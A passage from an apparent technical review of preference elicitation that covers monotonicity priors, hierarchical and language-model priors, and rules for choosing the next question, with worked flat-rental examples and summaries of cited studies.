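Each answer from the user is a training example. When the network's prediction is wrong, training adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. If a user keeps breaking a rule, the links that represent that rule weaken, and links that started near zero can grow to represent exceptions. Geisler and colleagues put the comparisons inside the network so that training could modify them too. The network could learn a tolerance, for instance, if a user ignores small differences in cost.

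### Accuracy when the rules hold and when they fail

Geisler and colleagues tested the network on simulated users with additive preferences that obeyed the rules. With the rules built in, it predicted about 84% of new choices correctly after 30 random comparisons. A network with random starting weights needed 50 to 75 comparisons to reach the same accuracy, so the rules reduced the number of comparisons by 40 to 60%.

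Some of this gain comes from questions an assistant doesn't need to ask. If the three attributes vary independently and half the flights have a layover, three in eight random pairs are dominated. Following the rules on those pairs and guessing on the rest would already give 69% accuracy. The gain would probably be smaller on a real market, where faster flights tend to cost more and fewer pairs are dominated. But the network with rules learns very little from dominated pairs, so leaving them out might reduce the answers it needs from 30 to about 19.

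To study what happens when the rules are wrong, Geisler and colleagues measure how far a user's ranking departs from them. They define the distance between two rankings as the probability that the two disagree about a random pair of options. A user's degree of violation is the distance from the user's ranking to the closest ranking that obeys the rules. A value of 0.19 means that even this closest ranking gets 19% of pairs wrong. There are infinitely many rankings that obey the rules, so the program estimates the closest one by drawing about 2,000 additive value functions at random. To create users who violate the rules, it takes a ranking that obeys them and shuffles some of the options.

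Accuracy stayed at about 85% with 30 answers and 92% with 50, even at a violation of 0.19. At 0.36, it fell to 76% and 78%, respectively. At 0.5, close to the maximum, the network with rules did about as well as the one without them.

The figure of 92% is surprisingly high. If no rule-abiding ranking gets more than 81% of pairs right, the network must have learned many exceptions from only 50 answers. More likely, the measure exaggerates the violation, because a random search can miss the closest ranking and ignores rankings that obey the rules without being additive. Shuffling is also a weak test, because it produces users with scattered exceptions rather than users like the tenant who consistently prefers a higher rent.

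Thirty comparisons require a user to look at 60 flights, so Geisler and colleagues also tried asking simulated users to sort flights into "like" and "dislike". Seven liked and seven disliked flights imply 7 × 7 = 49 comparisons, since the user prefers every liked flight to every disliked one. The network with rules reached 89% accuracy from these 14 flights, and the plain network reached 72%. The network with rules reached 94% from 49 separate random pairs, but this required almost seven times as many flights. With sorting, the network with rules needed 17 flights to reach 90% for a user who obeyed the rules and 28 for one with a violation of 0.5.

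### Adding an attitude to risk

Restificar and colleagues used answers from 27 hospital patients with serious illnesses such as cancer and heart disease. Each patient answered 24 questions about a gamble with an even chance of living *Y*₁ or *Y*₂ more years in a given state of health. The patient stated how many certain years would be just as good. This number, the certainty equivalent, shows the patient's attitude to risk. For example, a gamble between 4 and 20 years averages 12 years. A patient who would settle for 8 certain years dislikes risk, and one who would insist on 14 likes it.

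One set of rules contained only monotonicity: the patient prefers the gamble if both its outcomes are at least as long as the certain option and one is longer, and prefers the certain option if both outcomes are at most as long and one is shorter. For the gamble between 20 years and 4, these rules determine the patient's preference only when the certain option is at most 4 years or at least 20.

Another set added rules about risk. To compare answers about different gambles, Restificar and colleagues calculate where the certainty equivalent *CE* lies between the worse outcome *Y*₂ and the better outcome *Y*₁:

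$$PM = \frac{CE - Y_2}{Y_1 - Y_2}$$

They call this the proportional match. It is 0.5 for someone who is neutral about risk, 0.25 for the patient who would settle for 8 years, and 0.625 for the one who would insist on 14. The rules specify a range for it, say 0.55 to 0.75 for a risk-loving patient. The network then first predicts that the patient prefers the gamble to anything below 4 + 0.55 × 16 = 12.8 certain years, and prefers anything above 4 + 0.75 × 16 = 16 certain years to the gamble. The patient's answers only have to locate the certainty equivalent within a range of 3.2 years instead of 16.

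One answer also provides many training examples. A patient who is indifferent between the gamble and 8 certain years must prefer the gamble to 7 years, and 9 years to the gamble. Restificar and colleagues generated 50 random durations above the certainty equivalent and 50 below it, and gave them to both the networks with rules and those without.

They then trained each network on some of a patient's answers and tested it on the others. The network with the monotonicity rules was more accurate than the plain one, and the advantage was clearest when it had only one to seven answers to learn from. The network with the risk rules did better still, but Restificar and colleagues tested it only on patients who consistently liked risk, and such patients may be easier to predict.

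The paper also suggests saving questions by stopping the interview if the network predicts a patient's first few answers well, and asking more only if its accuracy later drops. This would catch patients whose attitude to risk differs from the one in the rules, provided the first few questions are ones these patients would answer differently from what the rules predict.

### Flexible models that know which way is up

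An additive model with positive weights is automatically monotone, but it cannot represent a tenant for whom a third room matters only when the commute is long. More flexible models can, but by default nothing in them favours a lower rent. A popular one is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole utility functions. It gives every option an expected utility and a margin of uncertainty, and treats options with similar attributes as having similar utilities:

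$$u(x) \sim GP\big(m(x),\, k(x, x')\big)$$

The function *m* is the expected utility before any answers, and *k* sets how closely the utilities of two options are related. Usually *m* is zero everywhere, so all options start with the same expected utility.

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) adds monotonicity to this model in two ways. It replaces the zero prior mean with a linear one, in which expected utility rises in a straight line with every attribute, all weighted equally. It also adds virtual comparisons, which are made-up answers that the user never sees. If rents run from £1,000 to £1,700 and commutes from 10 to 50 minutes, the best point is a £1,000 flat 10 minutes away and the worst point is a £1,700 flat 50 minutes away, whether or not such flats exist. Whenever the assistant selects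 a real flat for a question, it records that the best point beats the flat and that the flat beats the worst point.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested both techniques on simulated users with five attributes, and measured how good an option the system had found after each question. Both techniques helped at first, but keeping the linear mean throughout eventually led to worse results than the model that started from zero. Virtual comparisons caused no such decline. The best combination used virtual comparisons throughout and dropped the linear mean after five questions.

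The linear mean does harm later because, besides monotonicity, it assumes that the user cares equally about every attribute and that returns never diminish. Both assumptions are wrong for most people. Virtual comparisons add only what monotonicity implies, but they constrain only the two extremes, so the model can still predict the wrong winner when one ordinary flat dominates another. Zintgraf and colleagues leave open how to decide when to drop the linear mean. Dropping it after five questions worked for their simulated users, but a tenant weighing twelve attributes might need it for longer.

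They later used the system in a traffic project with the city of Amsterdam, which had simulated 256 ways of setting the traffic lights and other controls in a busy area. Removing the dominated settings left 75. Two traffic experts found settings they were satisfied with after answering 8 to 22 questions. The experts liked the tool, but the project did not test whether assuming monotonicity helped, since nobody ran the same system without that assumption.

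### A network that cannot prefer less

Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, build monotonicity in as a hard constraint. Training can set each underlying parameter *θ* to any number, but the network uses

$$w = e^{\theta}$$

as the weight of the link, and this is always positive. If each unit's output also rises with its input, then raising an attribute can never lower the final score. A theorem from 1997 shows that such networks can approximate any reasonably smooth monotone function on a bounded range. The constraint therefore excludes utility functions that fall when an attribute improves, but it does not force the network to use straight lines or to add up separate scores.

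The guarantee does not quite hold in practice. Wang and colleagues chose a unit called Swish, whose output falls slightly as its input rises toward about −1.3. A network of such units can therefore break monotonicity even though its weights are positive. Wang and colleagues also tried the sigmoid, whose output never falls as its input rises, and found that it performed almost as well, so using it would restore the guarantee with little loss of performance.

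The model learns from comparisons through a penalty, which is zero when the preferred option's score leads by a sufficient margin and otherwise grows with the shortfall. Wang and colleagues train eight networks on the same answers, starting from different random weights. Where the networks disagree about an option, the assistant should be unsure about it. Comparisons reveal only which option is better, not by how much on any absolute scale, so the scores need rescaling before they can be compared across networks.

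A prior can look neutral about each weight but be wrong about how the weights are correlated, and the user then has to answer extra questions to correct it. Wang and colleagues found this problem when they first tried a standard Bayesian network, in which each weight has its own independent prior. They illustrate it with a utility function of only two weights, one twice the other. Comparisons reveal the ratio of the weights but not their size, so the posterior correlation between them should be near 1. After 20 comparisons it was only 0.75, and it took about 100 to reach 0.95.

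The tests mainly compared the ensemble with a Gaussian process without the monotonicity assumption. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted simulated users' choices in six design problems, after 10 comparisons in the first two problems and 20 in the other four.

| Problem | Gaussian process | Monotone ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 90% | 92% |
| VLMOP3 | 86% | 92% |
| ZDT1 | 92% | 96% |
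| Vehicle safety | 82% | 86% |
| OSY | 82% | 88% |
| Car cab design | 84% | 96% |

Each figure seems to be based on 50 test pairs, so a gap of two percentage points is one pair. Over all six problems, the Gaussian process would have made 42 mistakes and the ensemble 25. The ensemble also found better designs. Monotonicity explains only part of its advantage. Removing the constraint made the ensemble's results worse, but it still beat the Gaussian process.

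The monotonicity constraint was especially useful when answers were unreliable. In one version of the vehicle problem, the random error in the user's judgement was almost as large as the whole range of utilities, so many answers were close to random. The Gaussian process deteriorated badly, but the ensemble still found reasonable designs because the constraint kept it from fitting many of the false patterns in the noise. On the one problem with a linear utility function, a linear model with positive weights did slightly better than the ensemble. All the simulated users had monotone preferences, so the tests could not show any harm the constraint might do when preferences are not monotone.

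### Priors from earlier respondents

Background knowledge can also come from data. If an assistant has already interviewed hundreds of tenants, their answers show which weights are common and which are rare. A hierarchical model treats each person's weights as a draw from one population:

$$w_i \sim N(\mu, \Sigma)$$

Here *μ* is the average weights, and *Σ* describes how much the weights vary between people and which weights are correlated. The assistant estimates both from earlier respondents and uses the resulting distribution as the prior for the next respondent.

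The calculation below shows how many questions this can save with the tenant. Suppose nine in ten earlier tenants were time-savers. The assistant repeatedly asks the tenant to weigh £200 against 20 minutes, and the tenant always gives the answer expected of their type. The assistant stops once it is at least 95% sure which type the tenant is.

| Tenant | Questions from even odds | Questions from the fitted prior |
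|---|---|---|
| Time-saver | 3 | 1 |
| Money-saver | 2 | 3 |

The fitted prior saves an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 questions per tenant. Typical tenants answer two fewer questions, while unusual tenants answer one more because the assistant needs more evidence before it concludes that someone is unusual.

The number of questions saved grows with the number of attributes, because *Σ* lets an answer about one attribute count towards others. Suppose tenants who dislike commuting also tend to care little about extra rooms, with a correlation of −0.8 between the two weights. Once the assistant knows the commute weight exactly, the variance of the room weight falls by 0.8² = 64%, without any question about rooms.

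Bonilla, Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, extend the Gaussian process to many people. The relation between two utilities is now a product:

$$k\big((t,x),(t',x')\big) = k_{\text{people}}(t,t') \cdot k_{\text{items}}(x,x')$$

How much one person likes an item is evidence about how much another person likes a different item only if the two people are similar and so are the two items. The program uses earlier answers to fit the settings that determine what counts as similar. For food in Japan, a person's region matters a great deal.

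Bonilla and colleagues fitted these settings to 50 people and tested the model on a survey in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. After each question, the system recommended one kind, and the loss was the share of the best possible utility that the recommendation missed. Over about 16 questions, the average loss was clearly lower than with two methods that ignored earlier respondents. It was also lower than with the same model at its default settings, so fitting the measures of similarity helped. The paper doesn't report how many questions this saved. The result suggests that building a prior doesn't require a large survey, since data from 50 earlier respondents was enough to help thousands of new ones.

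Recent systems use the same idea with different descriptions of the population. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) assumes that a hidden variable, such as the user's type, links all of a user's preferences. It learns the types from earlier users who answered all the questions, which lets a new user skip many of them. After each answer from the new user, it updates the probability that the user belongs to each type. It then predicts the user's other preferences by averaging the predictions for each type, weighted by these probabilities. If 80% of time-savers and 30% of money-savers want a lift, and the tenant is a time-saver with probability 77%, the chance that the tenant wants one is 0.77 × 80% + 0.23 × 30% = 68.5%.

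*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) represents a new user as a mixture of earlier users rather than as a type. Each comparison the new user makes changes the weight the system gives each earlier user. To predict which of two new screen designs the person will prefer, the system looks up visually similar pairs and combines the earlier users' choices on them using these weights.

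Such a mixture can work like a hard constraint. If every earlier user preferred the simpler of two designs, the model cannot predict that the new user will prefer the busier one, whatever the weights. A normal distribution over weights is less strict because it gives every possible weight at least a small probability, so enough answers can move the estimate to any of them.

The population average can also depend on what the assistant knows about a person, such as their age or whether they own a car. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) fits a hierarchical model of this kind to surveyed users as a benchmark for the priors a language model supplies. The adjustment for personal facts has its own prior, which keeps it close to zero unless the data support a larger effect. Without this prior, if the only three cyclists in a small survey happened to want large flats, the assistant could expect every cyclist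 to want one.

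## Choosing the next question

Once the assistant has a prior over the tenant's weights, it can calculate how each possible answer to a question would change that prior. It still needs a rule for deciding which question is best. The four common rules can each recommend a different question for the same tenant.

### Four rules and five questions

Suppose three flats differ only in rent and commute. Flat A costs £1,000 a month and is 40 minutes from work, flat B costs £1,200 and is 20 minutes away, and flat F costs £1,600 and is next door to the office. The assistant's prior has six possible commute weights, each shown here as the extra monthly rent a tenant would pay to shorten the commute by ten minutes.

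| Value of ten minutes | £20 | £60 | £120 | £140 | £240 | £300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants out of 100 | 50 | 35 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Best flat | A | A | B | B | F | F |

The assistant can ask the tenant to choose between two flats that are alike except that one is ten minutes nearer and more expensive. It can set the rent difference at £40, £100, £130, £200 or £270. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that tenants answer without error.

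| Extra rent | Possible weights left after "no" or "yes" | Information gain | Expected improvement in the final choice | Worst-case regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | 1 or 5 | **1.00 bits** | £0 | £200 |
| £100 | 2 or 4 | 0.61 bits | **£16.00** | £160 |
| £130 | **3 or 3** | 0.37 bits | £12.80 | £120 |
| £200 | 4 or 2 | 0.19 bits | £13.20 | **£80** |
| £270 | 5 or 1 | 0.08 bits | £6.00 | £160 |

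One rule is to ask the question that halves the set of possible weights. Here that is the question about £130, which leaves three weights whatever the tenant says. This rule works without knowing how likely each weight is, but here it picks a question that 93 tenants in 100 would answer the same way.

To maximise information gain, the assistant would ask whether the tenant would pay £40 for ten minutes. Half of all tenants would, so the answer provides one bit of information. But the assistant would recommend flat A after either answer. A tenant who refuses to pay £40 values ten minutes at £20 and should take flat A. A tenant who would pay it probably values ten minutes at £60, but flat B would still leave such tenants £24 a month worse off on average than flat A.

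Maximising the expected quality of the final decision avoids this. The usual measure is the expected value of information:

$$\text{value of a question} = \sum_{r} P(r)\,\max_{x}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(x) \mid r\big] \;-\; \max_{x}\, \mathbb{E}\big[u(x)\big]$$

Here *r* is an answer and *x* is a flat. The formula compares the best recommendation after hearing the answer with the best one before. If the assistant asks about £100, 85 tenants in 100 say no and get flat A, as they would have without the question. The other 15 get flat B, which is worth on average about £107 a month more to them than flat A, so the question is worth 0.15 × £107, or about £16 a month.

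Minimising worst-case regret uses no probabilities either. Regret is how much better off the tenant would have been with the best flat than with the recommended one. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, define the safest recommendation as the one that solves

$$\min_{x}\; \max_{w}\; \max_{x'} \big[u_w(x') - u_w(x)\big]$$

where *w* ranges over all weights that fit the answers so far. Before any question, that is flat B, with a regret of at most £200. After asking about £200, the assistant can recommend flat F to tenants who say yes, with no regret, and flat A to the rest, with a regret of at most £80. Only three tenants in 100 would say yes, but the rule counts what a mistake would cost them and not how rare they are.

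### Which rule suits which task

The answer about £40 would become useful if a flat 20 minutes from work came on the market for £1,080. Information gain is therefore a reasonable rule for an assistant that will later make many different decisions for the same person. If the list of options is fixed, expected decision quality is a better target.

It is also harder to compute, because the assistant has to work out the best recommendation after every answer to every possible question. In an experiment on 1,682 films, Vendrov and colleagues found that checking every pair this way took more than a day. Their faster method starts with two imaginary items, adjusts their attributes by gradient ascent to make a comparison between them as valuable as possible, and then replaces them with real ones. One version took less than a second to choose a question from a million books.

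Looking only one question ahead is another weakness. In simulations with the film data, exhaustive search improved recommendations most over the first two questions, but needed six questions to cut average regret to a tenth of its starting level. A crude rule of drawing two possible users at random from the prior and asking the actual user to compare their favourite films needed five.

The assistant must also decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the information gain. The system stops when even the best question has a negative score. Someone must then decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. It is much easier to weigh that minute against an expected improvement of £16 a month.

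Worst-case regret suits decisions where a rare failure would be serious. Vayanos and colleagues developed their method for public agencies, including the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority. In one year, the authority had 22,769 housing units become available, while over 66,000 people were homeless on any given night. Officials can compare two allocation policies but struggle to state exactly how they weigh fairness against efficiency. The method chooses comparisons that will improve the worst-case guarantee on the policy it finally recommends. It allows for inconsistent answers by limiting the total size of the errors.

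However, extreme caution can make questions look pointless. Vayanos and colleagues also study a rule that maximises the lowest utility the person could end up with. They prove that if the system can recommend any blend of the available options, no set of questions raises that guaranteed minimum. For practical use, they therefore assume the system chooses from a list of separate options.

### Cutting a polyhedron in half

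*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) turned the halving rule into a practical method for market research. The method treats each answer as an inequality. If a tenant picks a flat that is 20 minutes nearer instead of one with two more rooms, ten minutes must be worth more to them than a room. The weights that satisfy every inequality so far form a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape with one dimension for each weight, and each new answer cuts a piece off.

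A good question in this method has no dominant option, and each answer must be possible for some of the remaining weights. The answers should also be about equally likely. Finally, the cut should go across the longest dimension of the polyhedron, where the weights are least certain, because cutting along it would leave two long, thin pieces. The software finds such a question in three steps:

1. It finds the centre of the polyhedron and its longest axis. Calculating the exact axis would take too long with many attributes, so the software fits an ellipsoid to the polyhedron and uses the ellipsoid's axis.
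2. It finds the two points where this axis meets the surface. These represent two imaginary tenants who fit all the answers so far but differ as much as possible. One might care a lot about commuting and little about rooms, and the other the reverse.
3. It finds the flat each imaginary tenant would choose on the same budget, with every feature priced at its value at the centre. If ten minutes and a room are each worth £100 there, a budget of £200 buys one tenant a commute 20 minutes shorter and the other two extra rooms.

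The real tenant then chooses between these two flats. A tenant whose weights were exactly at the centre would be indifferent, because both flats have the same total value under those weights. The cut therefore passes through the centre. Most tenants' weights are some way from the centre, so they have a clear preference and find the question easy.

The same method works with four options per question. The software uses the two longest axes, which gives four imaginary tenants, and each answer leaves about a quarter of the polyhedron. After 12 error-free answers, about one part in 17 million would remain.

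Background knowledge adds inequalities before the first question, for example that a camera with better picture quality is worth more. If an attribute has four levels and nothing is known about their order, fixing the order leaves 1/24 of the possible weights. Two four-option questions would leave 1/16, so knowing the order rules out slightly more than two such questions would.

Toubia and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, who each answered 16 four-option questions about products with four attributes. The table shows how often the estimated weights predicted a person's favourite among new options. They estimated these weights with a hierarchical model, which uses other people's answers as a prior.

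| Answers | People | Random questions | Balanced fixed set | Fixed set tuned to the average person | Polyhedral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Varied | 53.8% | 54.0% | 54.8% | 52.7% |
| Noisy | Similar | 42.1% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 41.8% |
| Accurate | Varied | 62.7% | 59.0% | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Accurate | Similar | 75.0% | 66.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% |

The polyhedral questions did worst when answers were noisy. When answers were accurate, they did about as well as random questions for varied people and slightly better for similar people. They had a much larger advantage when the estimate used only the person's own answers. With accurate answers, they then reached 63.6% for varied people and 70.4% for similar people, compared with 58.4% and 63.2% for random questions. Knowledge about other people can evidently make up for poorly chosen questions, so choosing questions well matters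 most when there is no good prior.

A business school used the method to redesign its programmes for executives. 354 people answered 12 questions, each a choice among four programmes described by eight features such as format and tuition. Of those who started, 95% finished. To check whether the questions were balanced, Toubia and colleagues estimated each person's weights after every answer and used the estimate to predict that person's later choices. If the method works as intended, those predictions should be right only 25% of the time, because each question splits the remaining uncertainty into four equal parts. The results matched this almost perfectly.

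That is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone clicking at random would be equally unpredictable. The study shows that real people can complete such a questionnaire. Toubia and colleagues couldn't test whether it measures preferences more accurately than another one, because the school wanted a single method for everyone.

### Recovering from a wrong answer

The original method cannot recover from a wrong answer. Suppose a tenant who values ten minutes at £140 misreads the question about £130 and picks the cheaper flat. The assistant rules out every value above £130, so later answers can only bring its estimate close to £130.

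*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) solves this by keeping some probability on the weights that don't fit an answer. If people choose their favourite of four options 70% of the time, the method spreads 60% of the probability over the weights that fit the answer and 40% over the whole previous polyhedron. A quarter of that 40% also falls on the weights that fit, which brings their total to 70%. The number of overlapping polyhedra doubles with each answer, reaching 65,536 after 16, so in the field study described below the software started with the most probable ones and stopped after one second.

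A mixture of polyhedra can also represent a prior. For example, nested boxes around the average person's weights roughly approximate a bell curve. In a new simulation with eight questions per person, the 2007 paper measured the typical error in the estimated weights as a percentage of the average size of a weight.

| Answers | People | Random questions | Original method | Allowing for mistakes | Allowing for mistakes, with a prior |
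|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Varied | 66.9% | 59.9% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Noisy | Similar | 64.5% | 63.0% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Accurate | Varied | 58.3% | 49.7% | 48.7% | 44.8% |
| Accurate | Similar | 48.9% | 44.1% | 43.8% | 39.2% |

Allowing for mistakes reduced the error by at most 3%. Adding the prior reduced it by a further 8 to 11% when answers were accurate, but by less than 3% when they were noisy. Every column uses a hierarchical model to estimate the weights, so the prior in the last column affects only the choice of questions, and a well-chosen question helps more when the answer is reliable. The conditions were also favourable, because the prior approximated the distribution from which the simulated people came.

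The field study involved 2,255 wine drinkers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They answered questions about wines that differed in price, origin, type, winery and closure, such as a cork or a screw cap. They then ranked six cases of wine, and most had a 1 in 200 chance of winning one of their top choices. In Australia and New Zealand, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.48 for polyhedral questions that allowed for mistakes, and 0.45 for a fixed set tuned to the average person. In the American panels, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.29. The study did not test using a prior to choose questions, which gave the largest improvement in the simulations.

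### Sorting with a likely ranking

Some tasks require a person's whole ranking and have no attributes to work with, as when voters rank candidates. The background knowledge may then be a reference ranking, such as the consensus of earlier voters. *Preference Elicitation as Average-Case Sorting* (Peters and Procaccia, 2021) shows how many comparisons using a reference ranking saves.

They describe closeness to the reference with the Mallows model. It gives a ranking *σ* the probability

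$$P(\sigma) \propto \phi^{\,d(\sigma)}$$

where *d* is the number of pairs on which *σ* and the reference disagree, and *φ* is between 0 and 1. If *φ* is 0.5, each additional disagreement halves the probability. A typical person then disagrees with the reference on about 13 of the 120 pairs that 16 options can form.

The procedure takes the options in reference order and inserts each into the person's ranking so far. An ordinary binary search would begin in the middle of that ranking. Peters and Procaccia begin where the probability splits in half. With *φ* = 0.5, each new option has about an even chance of belonging in last place, a one in four chance of belonging second to last, and so on. The assistant therefore first compares it with the option now in last place. Half the time the new option loses and its position is settled. The expected number of questions per option is about

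$$1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} + 3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

however long the list is. The total therefore grows in proportion to the number of options, *m*, whereas sorting without a reference requires a number proportional to *m* log *m*. For 16 options, this procedure takes about 28 questions on average, compared with at least 44 without a reference. For 100 options, the figures are about 196 and 525.

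More generally, the expected number of questions is at most the entropy of the distribution over rankings plus 2(*m* − 1), and no procedure can average fewer questions than the entropy. Under the Mallows model, the entropy per option is at most *h*(*φ*)/(1 − *φ*), where *h*(*φ*) is the entropy of a two-way outcome with probabilities *φ* and 1 − *φ*. This bound is 2 bits for *φ* = 0.5 and 4.7 bits for *φ* = 0.9. Placing an option among 16 equally likely positions takes only 4 bits, so a loose consensus saves few questions on a short list.

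People may also fall into groups with different reference rankings, such as left-wing and right-wing voters. Not knowing a person's group adds at most log₂ *k* bits for *k* groups, which is one bit for two groups and ten for 1,024. Each of the 32,768 single-peaked rankings of 16 flats could also serve as the reference for one group, which would add at most 15 bits. People whose rankings are only nearly single-peaked would then still need to answer a number of questions proportional to *m*.

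The savings on real data were smaller. Peters and Procaccia used 68 sets of rankings from elections and surveys, along with ratings of jokes, and put the people in random order. They questioned the first ten people without a reference. Before questioning each later person, they fitted a model to all the rankings collected so far. This saved 10.1% of the questions on average. For ten kinds of sushi, the average number of questions per person fell from 23.4 to 21.0. For six candidates in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, it fell from 10.5 to 7.5. Voters whose rankings were far from the consensus had to answer more questions than others.

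The order of the questions may also influence the answers. Earlier people liked each new option less than the ones before it, so a voter may notice that it is expected to lose and choose against it to save effort. The next voter's reference would then look more like a consensus than it should. Peters and Procaccia suggest studying this in a laboratory, because their simulated voters always gave their true preferences.

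### Asking about what a person forgot to teach

A robot can get background knowledge from the same person it is about to question. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot arm that learns from a person's demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee. People can't attend to everything at once, so they might carefully keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to somebody sitting nearby.

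If the robot treats the demonstrations as equally reliable on every feature, it may infer that people like having hot coffee near them and then have to use its first questions to correct that mistake. Merker and colleagues instead first use an earlier method to sort the features into three groups. This method detects neglected features from how much they vary across demonstrations, and uses a language model to identify features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then builds a different prior for each group.

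| Feature | What the demonstrations show | Prior for its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | Careful teaching | Centred on the demonstrated weight, with little uncertainty |
| Distance to the person | Neglect | Flat, so every weight in the allowed range is equally likely |
| Distance to an apple | An irrelevant object | Concentrated near zero |

The robot chooses its questions by ordinary information gain. Nearly all its uncertainty is about the neglected feature, so it shows two movements that differ mainly in how close the cup comes to the person.

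In simulations with two kitchen and desk scenes, each robot started with ten demonstrations in which the teacher neglected one or two of four relevant features, and there were also four irrelevant objects. Merker and colleagues used the simulated person's true weights to score the movements each robot would choose. Compared with the standard approach, the new prior improved this score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when a robot was carrying a utensil and its teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

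A version that only moved the irrelevant weights towards zero helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned about the neglected features. But if the robot mistakenly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and performs worse until the person's answers supply a new one.

Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about and ask them to focus on it. Twelve people tried the coffee task in four conditions, with and without the new prior and with and without these explanations. They each answered 80 questions, ten in each of two tasks per condition. Both the prior and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

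The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so it did not test the sorting step on real people's demonstrations. The researchers also gave participants four goals, such as keeping the mug upright. This made it possible to score the results, but people who are unsure what they want might answer less consistently.

The drawback of these explanations is that a person who focuses on one feature doesn't show the robot how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, robots that gave explanations improved quickly at first and then got worse. Some participants noticed this problem. One didn't know how much priority to give the highlighted feature, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest including more features in the explanation as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected ones, but they have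 not yet tested when to do so.

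## Language models as a source of background knowledge

The priors described so far came from rules researchers wrote, from earlier respondents, or from the user's own demonstrations. A new service may have none of these. Language models are another possible source, because their training text contains a lot about what people want.

An assistant can ask a language model to predict a user's preferences before the user has answered anything, and the user's own answers can then correct a bad guess. Developers can also have a language model answer comparison questions in place of human raters, but then people may never see the pairs that the model got wrong.

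### From pounds to a prior

A language model can't sensibly state how much weight a tenant puts on rent, because weights have no natural unit. *Agentic-Priors* instead asks the model for amounts of money. In a test on Swiss travellers, it described each person to the model in a sentence (for example, a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes, travels second class and pays her own fare) and asked how many francs that person would pay to save an hour of travel.

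A formula turns each amount into a weight:

$$w_k = \frac{a_k \cdot s_k}{s_{\text{price}}}$$

Here *a* is what the person would pay for one unit of attribute *k*. The two *s* terms are standard deviations, which measure how much the attribute and the price vary between options. Suppose the model estimates that a tenant would pay £120 a month to shorten their commute by ten minutes, or £12 a minute. If the standard deviation is 15 minutes for commutes and £200 for rents, the commute weight is 12 × 15 / 200 = 0.9. The rent weight is always 1, so a typical difference in commute matters almost as much to this tenant as a typical difference in rent.

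When a choice has no usable price, the model rates each level of an attribute from −100 to 100. The researchers did this for credit cards, because the public data disguise the actual fees and interest rates.

The prior is a normal distribution centered on these weights, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, and the user's choices update it by Bayes' rule. This prior is wide enough to give a 16% chance that the tenant prefers a higher rent, whereas the soft prior in the earlier example gave 1%. The assistant may therefore use some of its first questions to rule out tastes that hardly anyone has. Adding monotonicity to the stated trade-offs might avoid this, but *Agentic-Priors* does not test the combination.

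*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025), an earlier system, starts from the user's own words. In the paper's example, a driver asks for safe routes with few turns and doesn't mind how long the drive takes. A language model turns this instruction into likely weights for safety, turns and duration, and the system then refines them using the driver's choices between routes.

MAPLE also uses the language model to avoid questions the driver can't answer, such as a choice between two equally safe routes. It ranks possible questions by how informative they are and asks the highest-ranked one that the language model classifies as answerable. Mahmud and colleagues prove that this helps whenever the model's classifications are better than chance. If people can answer half of all possible questions and the model classifies about 80% of them correctly, then by their formula the share of asked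 questions that people can answer rises from 50% to 80%, provided the list of candidates is long.

### Accuracy before the first choice

*Agentic-Priors* tested its method on seven datasets of choices between travel options, cars, beers or credit cards. Six datasets came from surveys, and the seventh recorded real trips in London. The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted the choices of 100 new users per dataset, without any data on those users' choices. The uninformed prior centres every weight on zero. The last column shows the results for a hierarchical model fitted to the choices and personal facts of hundreds of other people.

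| Dataset | Uninformed prior | AutoElicit | *Agentic-Priors*, task only | *Agentic-Priors*, with personal facts | Fitted to a survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8% | 69.3% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 22.9% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 48.9% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 46.0% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 41.1% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
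| Beer | 35.1% | 27.3% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

With personal facts, the language model's prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the uninformed one. The largest gains are slightly overstated, because the uninformed prior did worse than guessing on the Swiss and London data. Guessing would have been right 35% of the time on the Swiss data and 25% on the London data. Compared with guessing, the gain was 27 points instead of 37 on the Swiss data, and 37 instead of 40 on the London data.

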